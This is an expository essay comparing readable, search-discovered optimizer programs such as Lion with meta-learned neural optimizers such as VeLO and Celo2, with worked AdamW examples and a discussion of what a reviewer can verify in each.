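# Searching for readable programs instead of meta-learning neural components for AI training

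## Training components and the two ways a machine can design them

An optimizer is the part of an AI training procedure that computes how much to raise or lower each adjustable number in the model after each batch of examples. People have designed most optimizers by hand, but a machine can also design one, either as a set of neural network weights or as a few lines of code.

*PyLO* (Janson, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that downloads optimizers of the first form, which are small neural networks, from Hugging Face Hub, a public site for sharing models. The network turns statistics about the training run into a change for each number in the model being trained, but the rule behind the change is not written anywhere in the file. Lion, an optimizer of the second form, is a program with six assignments and a return line. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*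 (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports how a search over programs at Google produced it.

Readable programs and meta-learned neural networks can both serve as training components, meaning parts of the procedure that trains a model, not parts of the model itself. The choice between them matters to anyone who has to vouch for that procedure. A readable component may train worse models than an opaque one, and it isn't obvious what a reviewer gains in exchange, since a reviewer may be able to read a line without being able to approve it.

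### One training step

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers called weights. Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on a batch of examples. A language model's loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the word fragment that actually comes next. The gradient is a list that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. If a weight's entry is 0.2, raising the weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.002. To lower the loss, training moves each weight in the opposite direction to the sign of its gradient entry, and the learning rate sets how far.

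Write $\theta_t$ for a weight at step $t$, $g_t$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Gradient descent is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

The rule applies one learning rate to every weight. In *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers for language models, Ranganath (2026) considers this a real handicap because gradient sizes in these models vary greatly between groups of weights.

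Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a decaying sum of past ones:

$$u_t = \beta u_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, u_t$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a constant gradient makes $u$ grow towards ten times the gradient's size, while a gradient that flips sign at every step largely cancels out.

Adam adds a correction for scale. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

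$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ removes that bias and gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The weight then moves by $\eta\,\hat m_t/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all the gradients by a hundred hardly changes the step.

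The W in AdamW stands for weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Software libraries used to get this effect by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that in Adam the two are not equivalent: the penalty's gradient also passes through the division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW takes the decay out of the division:

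$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_t$$

On image recognition, Loshchilov and Hutter measured a test error 15% lower in relative terms than with the penalty. AdamW is still the reference optimizer for training language models, according to Ranganath, and any machine-designed replacement has to beat it.

In this example, a single weight starts at 0.5. The constants are the defaults of Kingma and Ba ($\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$) and $\lambda = 0.1$, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as typical for language models. The first gradient is 0.2, and the second has the opposite sign to show the effect of the averages.

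| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient $g$ | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| $m$ | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| $v$ | 0.00004 | 0.00004996 |
| $\hat m$ | 0.2 | 0.0421 |
| $\sqrt{\hat v}$ | 0.2 | 0.1581 |
| Subtracted for the gradient | 0.001 | 0.000266 |
| Subtracted for weight decay | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| New weight | 0.49895 | 0.49863 |

On the first step $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are equal, so the weight moves by exactly one learning rate before weight decay. A first gradient of 20 would have given the same move. The second gradient is negative, so plain gradient descent would have raised the weight on that step. AdamW lowers it again because the running average still includes the first gradient.

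Even a formula this short can mislead a reviewer, because the decay term has two forms that both look correct. Loshchilov and Hutter's original algorithm does not multiply the term by the learning rate. PyTorch, the most widely used training library, does, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) and the table above follow PyTorch. Under the original form, $\lambda = 0.1$ would take 0.05 off the weight in a single step instead of 0.00005, so a reviewer who copies a decay value from one form to the other is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

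As code, the rule is shorter still:

```
m = 0.9 * m + 0.1 * g
v = 0.999 * v + 0.001 * g * g
w = w - lr * (m / sqrt(v) + 0.1 * w)
```

The bias correction and $\epsilon$ are missing here. Chen and colleagues also left them out of the AdamW program from which their search started.

### Optimizer, reward and data filter

The optimizer takes in gradients and any history it stores, and outputs a change to each weight. Two other components can also be either readable programs or neural networks.

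A reward function scores a model's answer to a task, and training adjusts the model to raise that score. The opaque version is a reward model, a neural network that developers train on people's preferences between answers. A readable alternative is a rubric, a set of written criteria with a rule for combining the verdicts on each criterion.

A data filter runs before training begins. It takes a candidate document as input and outputs a decision to keep or drop it. The filter too can be either a neural network that scores documents or a set of explicit rules.

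A bad optimizer is usually easy to notice because the loss stops falling, but with a bad reward, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. A filter that drops the wrong documents may also go unnoticed, since nobody trains on the missing text to see the difference. These are some reason to think that being able to read the program matters more for the reward and the filter than for the optimizer, although the search for readable programs is most developed for optimizers.

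### Inner and outer training

Designing any of these components by machine involves two nested processes. Inner training fits a model using the component. Outer training improves the component across many inner runs. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, a survey, write the pair as follows, with $\omega$ for the component and $\theta$ for the model's weights:

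$$\omega^* = \arg\min_\omega \sum_i \mathcal{L}^{meta}\big(\theta_i^*(\omega),\, \omega,\, D_i^{val}\big), \qquad \theta_i^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}^{task}\big(\theta,\, \omega,\, D_i^{train}\big)$$

The right-hand part is inner training, in which the model fits the training data for each task $i$ while the component stays fixed. The left-hand part evaluates the trained models on held-out data and searches for the component whose models perform best in total across tasks. In the simplest case, $\omega$ is a few settings, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the learning rate and the model's initial weights as common ones.

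In the neural version, $\omega$ is a set of network weights. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) replaced the hand-written update rule with a small recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, and applied it separately to each weight of the model being trained. The outer score was the sum of the losses along the inner run rather than the more natural final loss, because with the final loss only the last step would have supplied information for improving the network. The outer training used ordinary Adam.

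The component can also be a program instead of a neural network. The outer loop still proposes a component, trains a model with it, measures the model, and uses the measurement to propose a better component. A network's weights are continuous, so the outer loop can change one by a thousandth and follow the slope of the score. Program statements are discrete, so an edit swaps a square root for a square or deletes a line, with no intermediate versions. This leaves no slope to follow. Hospedales and colleagues explain that searches over code therefore typically use reinforcement learning or evolution, which need only the scores of whole candidates.

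The two approaches are less distinct than this suggests. Programs contain continuous constants, such as the 0.9 above. On the neural side, *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), the largest attempt at a neural optimizer when it appeared, estimated the outer slope by randomly perturbing the network's weights, because small changes in them so sharply alter the outcome of a long inner run. Hospedales and colleagues class both approaches as meta-learning, the training of a component by how well the models trained with it perform. In practice the word mostly suggests the neural kind, which makes up the majority of the studies in their survey, so symbolic program search is a clearer name for the other.

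The outer loop is the same in both cases and does not select for clarity. Chen and colleagues scored each candidate on the accuracy or predictive quality of the models it trained. The program that scores best comes with no explanation of why it did, and in that respect it starts out no better than a network.

### Legible and reviewable

A component is legible if a person can read it and say what each part computes. It is reviewable if a person can accept or reject it by checking it against a stated requirement. Legibility makes a component easier to review but does not guarantee that it is reviewable.

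One of the programs that Chen and colleagues print, an ancestor of Lion, contains a line that clips the gradient to a limited range and then replaces it with its arcsine. Anyone with a calculator can work out that this turns 0.1 into 0.1002 and 1 into 1.571, so it barely changes small gradients and stretches large ones. The line is legible, but it is not reviewable for the requirement "this line improves training", because finding out whether it helps a large model train, harms it or makes no difference requires training models with and without it.

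A few lines later, the same program stores the hyperbolic cosine of its update in a variable. This looks odder than the arcsine but is easier to deal with, because the program overwrites the variable at the next step before using it. The line therefore has no effect on the weights, and a reviewer can delete it without doing a training run.

A more useful requirement for Adam is a cap on how far one weight can move in one step, leaving decay aside. Kingma and Ba give a cap of $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ learning rates, about 3.2 for their default constants, based on the extreme case of a gradient that was zero at every step before the current one. Because the rule is readable, anyone can test this claim. Suppose the gradient stays at zero for many thousands of steps and then equals 1 for ten steps in a row. At the tenth, $m$ is 0.651 and $v$ is 0.00996, so the weight moves by about 6.5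 learning rates, which exceeds the published limit. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the two averages gives a cap that does hold for these constants, about 7.3 learning rates. At its best, reviewing a readable rule can show in a few lines of algebra whether a stated requirement holds for every possible sequence of gradients, and can let a reader correct an error in the original paper.

### The case for searching over programs

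Chen and colleagues give three reasons for representing candidates as programs. The first is that an algorithm must become a program anyway before a computer can execute it. Strictly, this proves little, because a neural optimizer also runs as a program, one that reads a large table of numbers. The argument is stronger as a point about engineering, because an optimizer written as three lines of arithmetic avoids the practical problems of neural ones. Janson and colleagues wrote their library partly because the best neural optimizers had no PyTorch version and no convenient way to share their weights, and because evaluating a small network for every weight of the model slowed each training step.

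Their second reason is that people can analyse and understand programs more easily than networks, and can transfer them more easily to new tasks. The examples above make the claim about analysis hard to dispute, and ease of analysis also matters in industry. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announces a system in which language models write and improve code, lists interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment as advantages of a machine-found scheduling rule in Google's data centres. However, this is the company's account of its own product, and it includes no measurements of these advantages.

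Whether programs transfer better to new tasks is more doubtful. The neural optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues kept its lead over hand-written rules when the model in training had twice as many hidden units or a second hidden layer, but it stopped working when they changed the function that each unit applies to its input. Hospedales and colleagues say only that symbolic components "may have an advantage" in generalising across families of tasks. Programs can also fail to transfer. In the searches of Chen and colleagues, candidates kept improving on the small tasks used for scoring while getting worse on larger ones. A short rule has less room to memorise the quirks of its training tasks, which is a reason to expect better transfer, but each rule still has to be tested.

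The third reason is that the number of statements in a program gives a rough measure of its complexity, which makes it possible to prefer simpler candidates, and these often generalise better. A network has no equally natural measure, since two networks of the same size can compute functions of very different complexity. Most statements in a program from late in such a search have no effect on its output, so the count is meaningful only after these are removed. The count also depends on which functions the programs can use. Chen and colleagues included a function that blends two quantities in a chosen proportion, so each running average in AdamW takes one statement instead of the three needed for separate multiplications and an addition. Nor does the count reflect how easy a statement is to understand, since an arcsine counts as one statement, just like the square root in AdamW, whose purpose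 is well known.

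## Neural networks used as optimizers, and what can be checked in them

Replacing a learned optimizer with a readable program first requires knowing what the network does. VeLO, for example, is a learned optimizer that Metz and colleagues at Google trained to work on any model without tuning. Its user supplies only the planned number of training steps, whereas AdamW needs a learning rate and usually a schedule for changing it during the run.

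### How VeLO computes an update

The weights of a model come in arrays called tensors, for example the weight matrix of one layer. VeLO runs a large network for each tensor and a tiny one for each weight, which keeps the cost down because a model has far fewer tensors than weights. One training step goes like this:

1. Ordinary code updates a set of running averages. It averages the gradient over three timescales, with decay constants of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and it also tracks the squared gradient and the loss.
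2. For each tensor, a recurrent network with 512 units takes in summaries of these averages, the fraction of training completed, and signals that show whether the loss is rising or falling.
3. The recurrent network outputs a step-size value and a set of mixing proportions. VeLO uses the proportions to blend a stored bank of tiny networks into a single one for that tensor.
4. The tiny network, which has two hidden layers of four units, takes in information about one weight's value and gradients. It outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$ for that weight's update.

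Metz and colleagues write the resulting change to a tensor $p$ as

$$\Delta p = 0.001\, d\, \exp(0.001\, c_{lr})\, \lVert p \rVert_2$$

where $c_{lr}$ is the step-size value and $\lVert p \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the tensor's squared weights. If that root is 10, then $d = 2$ and $c_{lr} = 0$ give a change of 0.02.

This part is readable, and a careful reader will find two problems in it. The formula leaves out $m$, although the sentence before it includes $m$ in the update. It also gives an update of zero for any tensor whose weights are all zero, and many models start with their biases at zero. The released code may handle both problems, so a reviewer has to read it too. But a reviewer can't tell from the formula or the code what $d$ will be for a given gradient, because that depends on the optimizer's trained weights.

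### Evolution strategies and the cost of outer training

Outer training needs to know how a small change to VeLO's own weights would alter the loss of the models that it trains. Calculus can supply this by tracing the effect back through every step of the inner run, but over thousands of steps the traced values tend to explode or vanish. Metz and colleagues instead used evolution strategies, the random perturbation mentioned earlier. The method adds a small random change $\epsilon$ to all the optimizer's weights $\phi$ and trains a model, then subtracts the same change and trains another. Comparing the losses $L$ over $P$ such pairs gives an estimate of the slope:

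$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \epsilon_i\,\big[L(\phi+\epsilon_i) - L(\phi-\epsilon_i)\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the random changes. Suppose an optimizer has a single weight, $\sigma$ is 0.01 and the change drawn is also 0.01. If the model ends with a loss of 2.31 when the weight is higher and 2.35 when it is lower, the estimate is $0.01 \times (-0.04) / 0.0002 = -2$, so outer training should raise the weight. A real optimizer has many weights that all change at once, so a single pair gives little information about any one of them. The average over many pairs estimates the slope of a smoothed version of the score, and without this smoothing outer training is often unstable.

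The method takes a lot of compute, since each comparison needs two inner runs, and Metz and colleagues ran each of them to the end to score the final loss. Because only the final loss counted during outer training, the loss under VeLO may level off or even rise in the middle of a run, and an engineer watching the curve could stop a run that would have finished well.

Outer training also needs many varied tasks. Metz and colleagues generated them by sampling a type of model, a dataset, a loss function and details such as the number and width of layers. The models included image classifiers, small language models and other learned optimizers. The team then varied the tasks further, for instance by rescaling weights or lowering the numerical precision. Outer training ran on between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks, for a total of roughly 4,000 TPU-months. Moudgil, Knyazev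 and Belilovsky (2026) estimate in *Celo2* that this was about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

### VeLO's results and an independent test

Metz and colleagues evaluated VeLO on 83 small tasks, each of which takes less than an hour on one chip. They ran VeLO for 10,000 steps and measured how many steps Adam, with the best of 15 learning rates, needed to reach the same loss. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times faster on about half, and more than sixteen times faster on over 14%. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW. However, the 83 tasks resemble the ones in outer training, so they are a weak test of whether VeLO works on any model.

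Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four larger workloads from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks: predicting clicks on adverts (Criteo), reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI), recognising images (ImageNet) and predicting the properties of molecules (OGBG). They compared VeLO with five hand-written optimizers left at their default settings, which should if anything have favoured VeLO.

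Rezk and colleagues first tested the claim that VeLO needs no tuning by changing the one number the user supplies, the planned number of training steps. With the full number of steps that fit into the time budget, VeLO reached the training target on OGBG but missed it on Criteo. With 75% of that number, the results were reversed. The planned length therefore matters, and its best value varies by task. This is less damaging to VeLO than it sounds, because the schedules they used for the Adam family also need a planned length.

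In the comparison of final quality, every optimizer ran for the same number of steps. VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one workload, OGBG, with 0.0153 against 0.0165 for Adam. On ImageNet, its training loss was 0.1046, more than twice Adam's 0.0470. VeLO had the highest accuracy of the six optimizers on held-out ImageNet images, with 72.9% against 71.5% for NAdamW, but a baseline with tuned settings reached 77.4%.

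They measured speed as the time taken to reach the performance that the best optimizer had reached with three quarters of the budget. This table gives that time in seconds for Adam and VeLO, with a dash where the optimizer ran out of time.

| Workload | Adam, training target | VeLO, training target | Adam, validation target | VeLO, validation target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 3,746 | – | 7,644 | – |
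| FastMRI | 5,817 | – | – | 5,728 |
| ImageNet | 48,341 | – | – | 62,587 |
| OGBG | 9,277 | 13,215 | – | 8,779 |

The claim of a large speedup clearly fails on training data. On validation data, which the model does not train on, VeLO reached three targets and Adam one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO benefited from minimising the training loss less effectively, because several of the models were overfitting. They add that VeLO is slower per step and so completed fewer steps in the time allowed, which works like stopping early. Fewer steps can't be the whole explanation, because with equal numbers of steps VeLO reached all four validation targets and Adam only two. Their conclusion that VeLO does not provide faster training is sound for the training loss, but it understates VeLO's performance on validation data.

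The two evaluations also contradict each other on the workloads they share. Metz and colleagues gave Adam 20 trials with different settings. They found that VeLO matched or beat Adam on ImageNet and fell behind it on OGBG. Rezk and colleagues found the opposite on both. The benchmark had changed in between, and the settings for Adam differed, so VeLO's ranking depends on the test setup.

Metz and colleagues report several cases where VeLO fails. It falls behind hand-tuned optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-written optimizer that used a quarter as much data per step. It also gets worse as runs approach and pass 200,000 steps. When used to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, VeLO produced a worse gait than Adam with one training method, and with another the robot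 only learned to stand still.

### Cheaper successors

Later learned optimizers take much less compute to train, partly because their networks have less to do. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) split the optimizer into a network that computes each weight's update and a scheduler that outputs a single multiplier for all the updates at each step. They trained the update network first, froze it, and then trained the scheduler. Training took less than 24 hours on one GPU and used only four tasks, all classifying 8-by-8-pixel images with a network of 32 hidden units. To imitate a wider range of tasks, they rescaled the weights of the network being trained by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, which leaves its initial outputs the same but changes how it trains.

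Moudgil and colleagues then tested Celo on 17 new tasks. For each run they divided the final loss of tuned Adam by Celo's, then averaged the middle half of these ratios. Celo scored 1.20, where anything above 1 beats Adam. Training both parts together lowered the score to 0.89, which they attribute to meta-overfitting, meaning that the optimizer had adapted too closely to its four training tasks. A reduced copy of VeLO, with 64 units instead of 512 and trained on Celo's four tasks, scored 1.00. This gives little evidence about the full VeLO, which took 4,000 TPU-months to train.

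Celo's scheduler did not carry over to large models. In Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues removed it and let the user set the learning rate, giving up the goal of an optimizer that needs no tuning. They also added hand-written steps after the network. One comes from Muon, a recent hand-written optimizer that evens out the update to a weight matrix so that a few directions do not dominate it. Another rescales every update to a standard size. Outer training took 4.5 GPU-hours on the same kind of tiny image tasks, yet Celo2 stayed stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion weights. After trying seven learning rates for each optimizer, Moudgil and colleagues describe Celo2 as better than AdamW on that model in one part of the paper and as competitive in another.

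The newest work addresses the gap between short outer training and long real runs. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, point out that outer training normally restarts every model from random weights, so much of it goes to early steps that the optimizer already handles well. They save the state of an inner run at its lowest loss and often restart from there. Early in outer training, they also reward the network for imitating AdamW or Muon, then gradually replace this reward with one for lowering the loss. With under seven GPU-hours of outer training, their version of Celo2 beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon was best at 1.3 billion weights.

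*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports stable language-model runs of 100,000 steps with a learned optimizer whose outer training covered only 160 steps. In the main setup, the optimizer does not update the model's first and last layers, which convert text into numbers and back.

These results show that a learned optimizer can now handle a billion weights, so VeLO's account of its limits is out of date. They don't show that a neural optimizer beats the best hand-written rule at that size, and the models tested are far smaller than the language models companies deploy. The successors also contain more readable parts than VeLO does, which affects what a reviewer can establish.

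### What a reviewer can check from outside

A reviewer can start with the inputs, because people wrote the code that prepares them. VeLO's networks receive the weights, gradients and loss of the model being trained, the progress of the run, and the shape of each tensor. They do not receive the training examples, so a document can affect an update only through the gradients and the loss. A reviewer can therefore check a requirement such as "the optimizer has no access to the text" even though nobody can read the network.

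The inputs can also reveal a failure before anyone runs a test. VeLO represents progress by nine numbers of the form

$$\tanh\!\big(10\,(t/T - s)\big)$$

where $t$ is the current step, $T$ the planned total and $s$ a constant between 0.03 and 1.1. For $s = 1.1$, the number ends a normal run at $\tanh(-1)$, which is about −0.76. Someone who plans 8,000 steps and then continues to 10,000 pushes it to about 0.91, a value that never occurred during outer training. The formula thus gives good reason to expect trouble when a run goes past its planned end. Metz and colleagues confirmed this by experiment: across 620 tasks they compared four ways of extending a run, along with a single uninterrupted run, and simply carrying on was the worst choice in 52% of cases.

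The hand-written code after the network is just as useful to a reviewer. Celo2 divides each tensor's update by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry, and then multiplies by the learning rate. Leaving weight decay aside, the root mean square of the update therefore equals the learning rate, whatever numbers the network contains. This also loosely limits single weights. In a tensor with a million weights, one weight can move by at most 1,000 times the learning rate, and only if all the others stay still. A reviewer can establish these limits without understanding the trained network. VeLO's formula has no such step, so any limit on its updates would have to come from an analysis of its network's weights.

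All other checks require running the optimizer and observing what it does. Metz and colleagues recorded VeLO's step sizes on three small models and found that they differed by up to a factor of a million between tasks and between tensors, more than in any hand-written optimizer they examined. The steps also grew at the start of a run and gradually shrank afterwards, a schedule that nobody had programmed. Celo's scheduler outputs one number per step, so anyone can plot the whole schedule. Moudgil and colleagues plotted it and found a warm-up, a cyclic phase and a gradual decline.

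Such observations apply only to the cases someone has tried. VeLO did well on all 83 small tasks, but when Metz and colleagues used it on a language model with 100 million weights, many runs diverged. The signals inside the model had kept growing until the chip could no longer represent them precisely. Adding weight decay fixed this but introduced a new setting to tune. Metz and colleagues call learned optimizers "often even more inscrutable than hand-designed optimizers".

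### Looking for known mechanisms inside the network

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, tried to find out how learned optimizers work internally. They trained a separate recurrent optimizer for each of four small problems: linear regression, a standard test function of two variables, a toy classification task and handwritten digit recognition. The largest model trained on these problems had 82,250 weights. Each optimizer took only the gradient as input and achieved a lower average loss over a run than momentum, Adam and the related rule RMSProp, even though the researchers had tuned those three rules separately for each problem.

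A simple way to inspect a neural network used as an optimizer is to freeze its internal state, vary the gradient and plot the resulting change to the weight. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Clipping, which limits the effect of large gradients, flattens the ends of the line. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and an adaptive learning rate changes its slope. A reader can therefore recognise these mechanisms in a learned optimizer from its curve.

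To find out how the internal state changes over time, they searched for fixed points, which are states where the network stays put as long as the gradient is zero. Close to a fixed point the network behaves almost linearly, and its state separates into components that each follow

$$v_{k+1} = \beta\, v_k + \alpha\, g + \text{const.}$$

This is the momentum rule with a constant added. The decay $\beta$ is the size of an eigenvalue of the linear approximation, and a computer can calculate it from the network's weights. In the optimizer for the two-variable function, one component contributed most of the update. In some of the other optimizers, the eigenvalue exactly matched the best hand-tuned momentum setting, and those optimizers performed only as well as ordinary momentum.

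The same tools turned up three more mechanisms:

- **Clipping:** The curves flattened for large gradients. The optimizer for the two-variable function relied on this heavily, while the one for linear regression hardly used it.
- **Learning-rate schedules:** In the linear regression and digit optimizers, the internal state drifted from its starting point to a fixed point even without any gradients, and the slope of the curve changed along the way.
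- **Adaptive learning rates:** A run of large gradients pushed the state into a region where the slope was shallower. RMSProp and Adam also take smaller steps after large gradients, but they do it by division, while here the effect came from the movement of the state.

In the digit optimizer, the learning rate was also lower for biases than for other weights, and higher in later layers. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation, because the network might be responding to something else that varies with the layer.

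The momentum result is the strongest of these because others can recompute the equation behind it, but the equation holds only near a fixed point. Large or unusual gradients push the network away from that point, and those are the cases in which a reviewer would most want a guarantee. Because the equation doesn't cover them, it can't establish the largest step the optimizer could take.

It is also unclear how far the method extends to VeLO. A single curve can describe an optimizer whose only input is the gradient, but VeLO takes in many signals, and its recurrent networks exchange information across tensors and rebuild the tiny networks during training. Metz and colleagues list reverse engineering VeLO as an open question.

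Even for the small optimizers, Maheswaranathan and colleagues write that they lack "a holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together. They also did not show that the mechanisms account for the whole advantage over tuned Adam. They suggest extracting a compact optimizer from the network, perhaps by fitting formulas to it. This would test their account, because if the list of mechanisms is complete, an optimizer built from them alone should train models as well as the network does.

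## How the search that found Lion was run

Extracting a readable rule from a trained network requires guessing which formulas the network resembles. Chen and colleagues avoided this by searching among programs from the start, so anyone could read any candidate. Two earlier searches at Google explain many of their choices.

### Two earlier searches

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, searched over formulas for the weight update. A recurrent network, the controller, produced each formula as a string of five choices: two quantities, a function to apply to each, and an operation to combine the results. The change to a weight is then

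$$\Delta w = \lambda\; b\big(u_1(op_1),\, u_2(op_2)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate, $op_1$ and $op_2$ are the quantities, $u_1$ and $u_2$ the functions and $b$ the operation. Adam fits into one such string: take the running averages of the gradient and of its square, leave the first as it is, take the square root of the second, and divide. The result of one string could feed into the next, up to four in a row, and a typical search covered between a million and 100 billion formulas.

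To score a formula, the system trained a small image classifier with it for five passes over the data and measured accuracy on held-out images. Reinforcement learning then made the controller more likely to produce formulas like the ones that had scored well. On 100 CPUs this usually took less than a day. One of the two families of rules it found, PowerSign, uses the gradient $g$ and its running average $m$:

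$$\Delta w = \lambda\, e^{\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(m)}\, g$$

PowerSign multiplies the step by about 2.72 if the gradient has the same sign as its running average, and by about 0.37 otherwise. Bello and colleagues used it to raise a small model's ImageNet accuracy from 73.5% to 73.9%, but it did worse than Adam on a language-modelling test. When Chen and colleagues later tuned it for a newer kind of image model, it reached 77.4% on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for AdamW.

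Chen and colleagues blame the older search's restricted language. That language supplied the running average ready-made, with its decay fixed at 0.9, so no formula could change how the optimizer updated it. Lion requires a different update because it mixes the gradient and the average in one proportion to compute the step and in another to update the average. The paper's tests support this explanation. The older search could already use the sign of an ordinary running average, which scored 78.2% as an optimizer on the same image model, below AdamW. Lion scored 79.5%, so the part the older language could not express added 1.3 points, more than Lion's lead over AdamW.

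At the other extreme, *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for programs that defined an entire learning algorithm, including the model, using 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. Starting from empty programs, the search found a two-layer neural network and the code to train it by gradient descent. On a simplified image task, the best evolved program reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network.

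So much freedom makes good programs extremely rare. Even for linear regression, only about one random program in 10 million beat the hand-written solution, and that was with the program length fixed in advance and only the necessary operations allowed. Real and colleagues therefore made the tasks so small that one processor core could test between 2,000 and 10,000 programs a second. Chen and colleagues object to these toy tasks more than to the language. They kept much of the search method but restricted the programs to optimizers, which they could test on small versions of real models.

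### The language

Each candidate in the Lion search is a function that runs once per training step. It takes the weights `w`, the gradients `g`, the learning rate `lr` and two arrays, `m` and `v`, which start at zero and carry information from step to step. It returns the update and the new values of `m` and `v`. AdamW has the same inputs and outputs, so no candidate can store more history than AdamW does. This excludes any rule that needs three separate running averages for each weight.

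The body of the function is a list of assignments, and each applies one function to variables or constants. Momentum, for example, looks like this:

```
def train(w, g, m, v, lr):
    m = interp(g, m, 0.9)
    update = m * lr
    return update, m, v
```

Here `interp(g, m, 0.9)` computes `0.1 * g + 0.9 * m`. Chen and colleagues say in their main text that 45 functions are available, but their appendix lists 43. Most are calculator functions, such as square roots and cosines. The rest include norms, dot products, clipping and constants such as π.

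The language has no loops, conditionals or way to define new functions. Chen and colleagues tried all three in preliminary experiments and dropped them because the results did not improve, though they suspect that a better way of using them could lead to new algorithms. Without them, every statement runs exactly once per step, in the order printed, which makes programs easier to review.

### Mutations and redundant statements

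The search creates a new program by making one random change to an existing one. It can insert a statement, delete one, or alter one argument of a statement. If the argument is a constant, the change may multiply it by $2^a$, where $a$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two thirds of the time the new value is between half and double the old one. In the conference version of the paper, Chen and colleagues explain that this kind of mutation lets the search tune constants while leaving most of the program unchanged.

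No mutation touches more than one statement, yet many useful changes need several. Suppose a program contains AdamW's division of `m` by the square root of `v`. Three mutations could turn it into a rule that keeps only the sign of `m`:

```
a = m * m         # first mutation, no effect yet
b = sqrt(a)       # second mutation, no effect yet
update = m / b    # third mutation, b replaces the old divisor
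```

The first two lines do nothing until the third uses them. If the search deleted useless statements at once, it could never take this path, so Chen and colleagues let them accumulate. By the end of a run, about 70% of the statements in a program had no effect on its output. These statements make the programs harder to read, although readability is supposed to justify using programs.

Real and colleagues found another problem, which is harder to spot. An evolved program might set its learning rate to the dot product of a vector with itself only because the result happened to be a good value on the tasks used for scoring. On other tasks the value was wrong, and tuning the program's constants did not help because the learning rate was not one of them. A person had to find the line and replace the dot product with a constant, which took a lot of time. Someone reading such a line may well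 look for a mathematical reason that doesn't exist.

### Evolution from AdamW

The procedure that decides which programs to mutate is called regularized evolution. It keeps a population of 1,000 programs and repeats this cycle:

1. Pick two programs at random.
2. Copy the one with the better score and mutate the copy.
3. Score the new program and add it to the population.
4. Remove the oldest program, whatever its score.

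Each program stays in the population for 1,000 cycles. In that time the best program is copied about twice on average and a middling one about once, so selection is gentle. Real and colleagues generally picked ten programs per cycle, which would give the best one about ten copies. Gentle selection keeps the population varied for longer but slows progress. Removing programs by age also limits the effect of luck, because the line of a program that scored well by chance dies out unless its descendants score well too.

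Chen and colleagues filled the first population with AdamW. They had good reason not to start from random programs, as a rough count shows. With $n_f$ functions, $n_v$ variables and $n_a$ arguments per statement, the number of possible programs with $l$ statements is about

$$n_p = n_f^{\,l}\; n_v^{\,n_a l}$$

AdamW takes nine statements in this language. With 43 functions and two arguments per statement, each chosen from only the five input variables, the formula gives about $2 \times 10^{27}$ programs of that length, before counting the choice of constants. Chen and colleagues tested two million random programs on a task that needs little compute, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW. Good programs are therefore rare, but two million is too small a sample of this space to show how rare.

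To check whether the search was only tuning the constants of AdamW, its starting program, Chen and colleagues ran a version in which mutations could change only the constants, and gave it four times as much compute. The full search still clearly beat it on the scoring task, so changes to the program's structure must have contributed. The full search also beat a random search with four times the compute.

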